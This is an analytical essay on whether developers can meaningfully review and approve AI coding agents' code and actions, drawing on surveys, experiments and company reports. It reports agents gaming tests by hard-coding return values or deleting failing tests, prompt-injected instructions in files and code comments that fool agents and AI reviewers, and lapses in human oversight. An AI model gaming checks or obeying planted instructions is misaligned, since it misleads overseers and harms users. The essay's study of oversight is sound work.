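In a study of ordinary professional work at Cisco, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing program over the ten months ending in May 2006. They used a tool that recorded the time they took and the defects they found. The tool's maker analysed the 2,500 reviews and, in CM Crossroads, advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

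Those limits are based on the number of defects found per thousand lines, which can fall as reviewers read faster even if they find just as many defects an hour. Reviewers found around 15 defects an hour. Someone who finds 15 an hour at any speed will find 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, but only about 17 when reading 900. Conley, who blogged about the study, was suspicious of such a steady rate, since it ought to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience. Reviewers may also have slowed down for faulty code and hurried through clean code, in which case the defects also affected the speed.

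If reviewers find about the same number of defects per hour however much code they cover, a team that relies on review will miss the extra defects when reviewers get twice as much code in the same hour.

### How much faster would reviewers have to read?

The figures from the company that told its developers to double their output allow a rough estimate. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled there, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61:

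2.0 × (61 ÷ 35) ≈ 3.5

If reviewers spent the same amount of time as before, they would have had to read 3.5 times as fast to cover every line. At their old pace, they would have read about 29% of the lines. A reviewer who used to read 200 lines an hour would have had to read 700, well above the Cisco limit.

Multiplying by the change in median pull request size only approximates the change in total code, which depends on the average size. Dividing the company's monthly lines per developer by its monthly pull requests gives an average of about 247 lines in early 2025 and 282 in April 2026, a rise of only 14%. A few very large pull requests probably dominate those averages, and some may contain machine-generated files that nobody would read line by line, so the median is probably closer to what an ordinary review involves.

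The factor of two also includes pull requests that no human reviewed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number each reviewer handled rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Increase in lines per reviewer | Using median size | Using average size |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Only those with a human review | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |

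Even on the lowest of these estimates, reviewers who spent the same number of hours on review would have had to read 1.7 times as fast or skip more than 40% of the lines. Nobody measured how long they spent reading, so they may have spent more of their week on review. But the rise in approvals without comment at the company suggests that they didn't fully keep up.

### Watching a machine while doing something else

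People also miss more when checking competes with other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

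After about 20 minutes, the people whose system's reliability was constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The lapses seem to have required both a predictable machine and something else to attend to.

A developer who runs three agents while answering messages has to divide their attention. A developer who waits for a single agent and then reads its output is more like the participants who only had to monitor, and will probably catch more errors. But waiting uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

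Experience may not solve the problem. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts become complacent about automation too, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

The constant group in the 1993 experiments included people whose system was unreliable, so the experiments don't show that people pay less attention to better machines. Research on rare targets is more relevant. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed a larger share of the objects when only a few images contained one. Someone who has found nothing in the last fifty images is likely to give up sooner on the next one.

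If code reviewers behave the same way, they will check changes less thoroughly when the agent is more reliable. If one in five of an agent's changes has a serious fault, the reviewer finds something most days and has good reason to read each change to the end. If a better agent makes a serious fault in only one change out of 200, the reviewer can go weeks without finding any. The next fault may be no harder to see, but the reviewer is more likely to stop reading before reaching it.

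Unlike someone searching an image, a code reviewer can run the program or reason about what it should do, so the effect could be smaller than in the experiments. It could also be larger, because an agent's mistake can look just like correct code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

### Which actions do developers approve without looking?

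Wu and colleagues also asked their 203 agent users to rate how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secrets such as passwords, changing the settings of live systems, and running destructive commands. The researchers recruited these users in August and September 2026, partly through social media and referrals and partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

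The 64% figure includes anyone who often approved at least one of the seven types this way, even if they examined the other six. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That gap could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

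Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. These developers might also be more cautious in general.

Reviewing code carefully can't make up for approving an agent's actions carelessly, because an action may leave no trace in the code. While fixing a bug, an agent could copy a file of passwords to an outside server without changing the finished fix. A record of the agent's actions would show the copying, but only 20% of respondents logged or audited agents' actions.

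Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't appear to compensate with closer checks. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Wu and colleagues compared each rating with how often developers approved each type of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions this way more often. Those developers were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

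How much autonomy developers gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities accounted for 2%. If developers had adjusted their supervision mainly to the risks of each activity, activities should have accounted for more of the variation.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't check more closely either. Of the 147 respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

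Learning about an incident probably doesn't make anyone careless. People who approve actions quickly may have more incidents to report, or may recognise their own shortcuts as a worrying practice. More troublingly, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

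Time pressure also affects code review. Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agents' code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% said line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. That fits the flight-simulator result, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and the survey can't show which came first.

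These answers all depend on what respondents meant by close review and how honest they were about it. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished suspiciously fast. They didn't ask whether developers had set up lists of commands that the agent could run without permission, which would mean fewer prompts to approve. They treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since some requests, such as listing the files in a folder, don't need close review.

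### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice a dangerous permission request. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

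Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The research on rare targets would predict this drop, since each harmless request gives people another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But the testers who answered 50 or more requests may have got that far by skimming from the start, so fatigue or habit may not explain the whole drop.

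Real developers would probably do better than these testers, because their own files and jobs are at stake. Anthropic also had a reason to want the testers to do poorly, since it was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, if developers caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would let through nearly 60% of them.

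The figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. Users' settings are more revealing. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

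### Stepping in instead of approving

Experienced users rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code up to early 2026, when it still asked permission for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions.

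Anthropic also counted interruptions per turn, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic argues that the experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving each step.

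The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A beginner can stop an action by refusing the permission request, while someone who has switched the requests off has to interrupt, so the rate could rise even if both watch equally closely. The comparison of approvals also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. They may have been keener to delegate from the start.

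People's reasons for interrupting also suggest that they were mostly steering the work. They wanted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Developers gave similar reasons in a survey by Wu and colleagues, where 65% intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

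Interrupting an agent also works only if the developer notices a problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a developer reading an email could miss all of it. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

Many developers now see far fewer permission requests. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began turning on the automatic check by default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Wu and colleagues ran their survey in the same weeks, so their results describe a form of supervision that was already becoming less common.

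### Will developers still know what to look for?

Developers can only catch an agent's mistakes if they understand the code, and using AI may stop some of them from learning it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this in a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half could ask an AI assistant in a sidebar, which could see their code and would write the answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

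In Anthropic's study, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group's average was therefore about a quarter lower, though Anthropic describes the 17-percentage-point gap as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find errors in code and work out their causes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance.

People who worked by hand made more errors along the way, and the researchers think that fixing those errors taught them to debug. If so, the time a developer spends on a confusing error message is partly training for reviewing someone else's code later. An agent that fixes its own errors before the developer sees them would take away that practice.

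Among people who used AI, scores varied with how they used it. Four people handed all the coding to the assistant, finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took about two and a half minutes longer and averaged 65%, almost as much as the people without AI. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may just reflect a greater interest in learning.

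The experiment gives more reason to worry about future reviewers than about current ones. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether people who use AI for a year become worse at debugging or catch up with practice. The participants were also learning something new, while a developer with ten years' experience may lose little by delegating familiar work. They used a chat assistant, and because an agent does more of the work itself, developers might learn even less from using one, unless they spend some of the time it saves asking how the code works.

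### The case for checking less

Carefully reading every agent request can be a poor use of time if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous and checking each request takes 20 seconds. A developer would spend about 55 hours reading for every dangerous action. That is worthwhile if the action could wipe a customer database, but not if the worst likely outcome is a deleted scratch file that takes a minute to restore.

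Developers seem to save some of their attention for decisions that matter more. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Correcting a misunderstanding in a plan can save an hour of wasted work, and misunderstandings are the main reason developers intervene. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Developers who direct their attention well should also check more closely where failures are most serious, but the answers from developers on safety-critical systems suggest the opposite.

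At the company with the doubling target, reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes. The researchers compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-created with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. So review at the company seems to have become thinner because of the volume of changes, not because reviewers trusted AI more than colleagues. The labelled changes may have been unusually complex, though, and by the end about 90% of pull requests had the label, which left few others for comparison.

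The company's flat revert rate is a further, weaker sign that lighter review did no obvious harm.

Better agents may also need less checking, even if people become worse at it. Suppose an older agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of every 1,000 changes, and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 30 get through. A newer agent makes only 10 such mistakes, but reviewers have grown used to clean code and catch only 40%, so six get through. Even with no review, the newer agent would let through 10 mistakes, compared with the older agent's 30 after review.

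That gain can disappear if the team merges more code. If it merged 5,000 changes with the newer agent instead of 1,000, 30 mistakes would get through, as many as before. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. An agent might stop making obvious errors long before it stops making subtle ones that expose customers' data, and reviewers who have lost the habit of checking closely will be least prepared to catch those.

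### Safety arguments that rest on a human reader

Companies often justify giving agents access to important systems by saying that a person approves the actions or reviews the code. How much safety this adds depends on how many dangerous actions or faults the person catches, and having an approval step is weak evidence that they catch many.

Suppose 100 developers each review 200 agent actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Together they would see about two dangerous actions a day. If they caught the same 13.6% as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one every four days and approve the rest. At the 5% rate found late in long sessions, they would stop about one every ten days.

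Adding more human checks helps less than it would if reviewers missed faults independently. Suppose the developer who directs the agent and a colleague who reviews the result each miss 30% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, 9% would get past both. But they may miss the same faults because the code looks plausible, because both are busy, or because each relies on the other to have read it closely. In the worst case, the colleague misses everything the developer missed, and 30% get past both.

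A catch rate also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A company might test its reviewers with an agent that makes frequent mistakes, find that they catch 70%, and assume the same rate for a better agent. If the research on rare targets applies to code, the reviewers will catch a smaller share once mistakes become rare. To find out, the company would have to plant occasional faults in normal work, remove them before release, and repeat the test as its agents and workloads change.

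Anthropic's testers overlooked commands that were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. Deliberately hidden dangers would probably be harder to catch. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, and can make the resulting action look routine. Even a developer who reads the approval request closely may miss the danger, because they have to understand what the action will do, not just recognise an alarming word.

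Anthropic argued in its February study that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without necessarily approving every action. That is more realistic than expecting developers to read everything, and it works well for mistakes they can undo, but not for a leaked password or an email already sent to a customer. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models couldn't be reversed, though the figure is rough because it relies on Claude's own classification of individual actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in an afternoon would take about four that nobody could undo, and a developer who reads the results at the end of the day would be too late to stop them.

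## What reduces the load of checking without weakening it?

The most promising approach is to let automated checks handle low-risk changes and have people review only the rest, though the main evidence for it is one company's account of its own system. Developers also rate some simpler measures highly, such as having authors review their own changes first. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from opinions and company records, so it's unclear how much time the proposals would save or how many faults they would let through.

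### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on possible faults, often within minutes. By August 2026, nearly everyone at the company that Newman and colleagues studied had encountered one. Of the 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI for review themselves, most of them at least half the time. When asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had lowered it. Reviewing had become faster according to 68% and slower according to 11%.

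Yet none of four measures of how much respondents used or encountered AI review was linked to less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't.

This doesn't show that AI review fails, because people with too much to review have the most reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviewing could fill eight hours a day. Suppose AI cuts a review from 30 minutes to 15. A reviewer who uses it on 40 pull requests a week spends 10 hours instead of 20, but that is still more than the five hours a colleague spends reading 10 pull requests unaided. Only 1% of the people surveyed had no experience of AI review, which left few to compare with. Some reviewers may also have used the time they saved to read more closely, which would improve their reviews without shortening the queue.

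The favourable opinions are weak evidence too. Developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex that often. Someone also has to check the comments, and 89% of respondents had checked whether an AI comment was valid or relevant. Almost half often worried, after relying on AI, that their own review had been too shallow. This was the only major problem for which respondents offered no helpful strategy.

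### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A second reader helps only by noticing things the first one missed. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace most human review, but concedes that a model may overlook the same kinds of security flaw it tends to write.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults in code written by people. An agent built on the same model then writes code with 100 faults, 40 of which come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, such as assuming that prices include tax. The reviewer catches none of those 40 and 48 of the other 60. As a result, 52 faults get through, instead of the 20 expected at an 80% catch rate. Running the reviewer again might catch most of the 12 it missed among the other 60, but not the 40.

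Monperrus suggests using several reviewers, possibly built on different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. This helps when the reviewers miss different faults, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 10% of sound changes, a person will have to look at 27% of sound changes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers rated multiple agents or repeated passes as very useful, though one interviewee noted that the extra agents sometimes found the same issues. To learn how often its reviewers miss the same faults, a company has to record which faults each one misses, because separate catch rates don't show the overlap.

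Hidden instructions, such as a code comment with an order to approve the change, can fool AI reviewers too. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, advises companies in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* not to give review bots passwords or access they don't need.

### Tests and proofs

An automated test runs the program and checks what it does, so nobody has to work that out by reading the code. Once written, the test can check every later change without taking up anyone's attention. A test that takes an hour to write and saves five minutes of reading per change will have saved as much time as it took to write after 12 changes.

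An agent can pass a test without doing the job. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes this happening at StrongDM, a security software company with a team that writes no code by hand. StrongDM's agents took shortcuts such as making a function always return "true", which was enough to pass a narrow test. OWASP warns that agents also delete or loosen failing tests, or write new ones that treat the faulty behaviour as correct.

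StrongDM's team wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judged what fraction of the program's runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

This replaces much of the reading with deciding what the software should do. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 on tokens per engineer per day. Over 21 working days that comes to at least $21,000, about 25 times what the company with the doubling target spent per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. The model that judges the runs may share the coding agent's misunderstandings. McCarthy gives no figures on defects.

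A formal proof can offer a stronger guarantee than tests because it shows that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, not just the inputs tested. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so developers don't have to trust the agent that wrote it or read all of the code.

Developers who rely on a proof still have to read the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Proofs therefore suit software with exact requirements, such as encryption, better than a booking page that customers should find easy to use. Agents may make proofs much easier to write, but someone will still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

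### Saving people's attention for risky changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes skip human review. Over the previous year, the average change at Meta had doubled in size and each developer had submitted 51% more changes, so the number of lines per developer had roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

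A typical agent-written change has to pass several stages to skip human review. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product. A language model reads the change and approves it only if it can place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change fails any stage, a person reviews it. If it passes them all, it merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

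The limits depend on where the change came from. For agent tasks with a good safety record, the 50% of changes with the lowest risk scores can qualify, while the default for changes written by people is only the lowest 5%.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at a third of the rate. But RADAR chooses safe changes, so they should cause fewer problems however well it reviews them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of that 10%, even if nobody reviewed them.

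Experts at Meta also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is more reassuring, but it's hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have caught. A better test would be to send a random sample of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and count the serious faults they find.

Reviewers might also do better when they read only the risky changes. Suppose five of every 1,000 changes have a serious fault. Someone who reads them all finds at most one fault per 200 changes. The riskiest 100 changes, by the same risk score, would contain three of the five faults, or about one per 33 changes. Reviewers would read 90% fewer changes, and if the research on rare targets applies to code, they should catch a larger share of the faults in the changes they read. Only the automated checks could catch the other two faults.

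If easy changes skipped human review, reviewers would lose the rest those changes gave them, so each hour of review would probably be harder. They would also see less of the codebase. Companies also need sensible rules for sorting changes. In the online writing that Agarwal and colleagues analysed for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, practitioners argued that risk-based rules get most changes through faster and that requiring a person to approve everything adds delay.

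### Limiting the damage an agent can do

Developers also have less to check if an agent can't do much harm. OWASP recommends running agents in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the developer's computer, with temporary passwords and no internet access unless the task needs it. If an agent deletes every file in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the code, the developer loses only the agent's work. Developers can let the agent act freely there and concentrate on checking what leaves the sandbox.

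In more than half of the comments about autonomy in Wu and colleagues' survey, respondents asked for limits like these, a clearer view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo it. The researchers propose that agents confirm the goal before starting, take low-risk actions automatically, get approval for risky ones, and be barred from some actions entirely. Agents would also show which files an action will change and save checkpoints so that developers can reverse mistakes.

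Previews seem promising because developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. But Wu and colleagues leave their proposals for future studies to test, including whether previews improve developers' decisions or only make them more confident. Restrictions also take time to set up, and an agent without internet access can't download a missing library. If it has to request an exception every few minutes, the developer still has to keep answering approval requests.

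### More work for the author

Newman and colleagues asked developers which other strategies they had used or seen at work, and which two had helped most with review. These are ten of the fourteen:

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
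| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |
| Developers get training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
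| Meetings or messages promote better review habits | 22% | 3% |

People chose from strategies they had used or seen, so a rare strategy couldn't score highly. Training scored only 10%, but most of the people who had come across it put it in their top two. These results are opinions, and Newman and colleagues stress that they haven't shown any of the strategies works.

Self-review can reduce the total work as well as shift it from the reviewer to the author. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes finding and explaining a fault, the author spends 10 remembering the task and fixing the fault, and the reviewer spends five checking the fix. If the author had found the fault in 10 minutes before submitting and fixed it in five, the total would have fallen from 30 minutes to 15, none of it the reviewer's. This works because authors usually know what their change is for. An author who has never read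 the agent's code has much less of an advantage.

Newman and colleagues recommend that developers run an AI reviewer on their changes and deal with its comments before asking a person to review them. One engineering manager they interviewed told the team to do this, then ran the same AI review again to see who had done it. The manager also wanted each change to come with a short plan explaining the design and the reasons for it. Because an agent can write a convincing plan, a reviewer may learn more by asking the developer a question directly.

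Smaller changes are easier to read, but splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code. An agent can quickly cut 1,000 lines into ten pieces, and the reviewer then has to work out how they fit together. On one interviewee's team, several open pull requests depended on each other, which made it impossible to know what merging them would do.

Documentation can help both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it. If developers write down why an odd-looking function has to stay, they won't have to explain it in every review. But one interviewee found that agents sometimes treated old decisions as strict rules, which created more friction.

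### Slowing down

Teams could also match the pace of writing to the pace of review. In the earlier example of a review queue, agents helped a team write 50 pull requests a week when its reviewers could read only 25. The wait for a new one is roughly:

wait in weeks = pull requests in the queue ÷ pull requests reviewed per week

If the reviewers keep to their standards, the team merges 25 pull requests a week, with or without a limit on the queue. Without one, the queue holds 100 after four weeks, so a new pull request waits four weeks. If the team allows only 10 in the queue at a time, the wait is two working days. The limit also gives authors who can't submit more a reason to help with reviewing.

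Meta's RADAR system similarly caps how many changes each type of agent task can produce, at between 10 and 2,000 a day. Adams and colleagues don't separate the effect of these caps from the effect of the rest of the system, though.

Running fewer agents at once would reduce the task switching that developers in the Microsoft interviews found burdensome. However, that study's experiment tested a dashboard, so it doesn't show whether limiting the number of agents helps. A fixed limit would also work poorly for some tasks, because three agents that need constant correction are harder to supervise than six that rarely need it.

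The Berkeley researchers suggest planned pauses as part of an "AI practice", their term for shared habits about when to use AI and when to stop. The idea is sensible but untested. Pauses won't help much if the target stays the same, because people will have to make up the work later.

What companies measure can therefore matter as much as the pauses. Newman and colleagues advise against targets for lines of code, pull requests or review speed, since AI makes these easy to game. They suggest measuring quality in several ways and giving credit for reviewing in performance evaluations. Wu and colleagues similarly want managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it. Both ideas need some care, because rewarding the number of review comments will probably produce many trivial ones.

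### Should people have to review code at all?

StrongDM's team has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". StrongDM says on its website that people specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

Monperrus makes the best case for dropping most human review. If hurried reviewers approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, requiring their approval slows the work and gives a false sense of safety. Unlike StrongDM, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

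The evidence on hurried review mostly supports this criticism, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers are good enough to take over. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on a benchmark in which agents fix known problems in Python projects. Reviewers have to notice bugs that nobody has described yet, which the benchmark doesn't test.

By contrast, OWASP's guidance requires a person to review, understand and approve every AI-generated change, and doesn't accept an AI's approval as a substitute. The best argument for this is that an agent's own tests can repeat its mistakes, and a tool can't be held responsible for the harm its code causes. Defra, the UK government's environment department, also calls human review essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's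 approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't prepared for it.

However, naming someone responsible for the code doesn't give them time to understand it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. If a company follows OWASP's rule but doesn't reduce the amount of code or add reviewers, it may have someone to blame without being much safer.

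Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, chose a less strict rule. Its *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor bans AI tools, but states that contributors should understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it. The resolution doesn't call for a second reviewer, although Newman and colleagues describe Debian as requiring human review of every pull request. A proposed ban on AI contributions failed, with 144 members ranking it above "none of the above" and 257 ranking it below. Debian's rule gives the checking to the person who saved time by using AI, which makes sense for a project that can't simply hire more reviewers.

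Monperrus and OWASP both want a person to approve high-risk changes, but they disagree about routine ones. Meta's record suggests that a company with good tests, a reliable risk score and a quick way to undo mistakes can stop reviewing some routine changes by hand without obvious harm. StrongDM applies its rule to security software, where an undetected fault could be much more serious, and McCarthy's account includes no comparable record of reverts or incidents.
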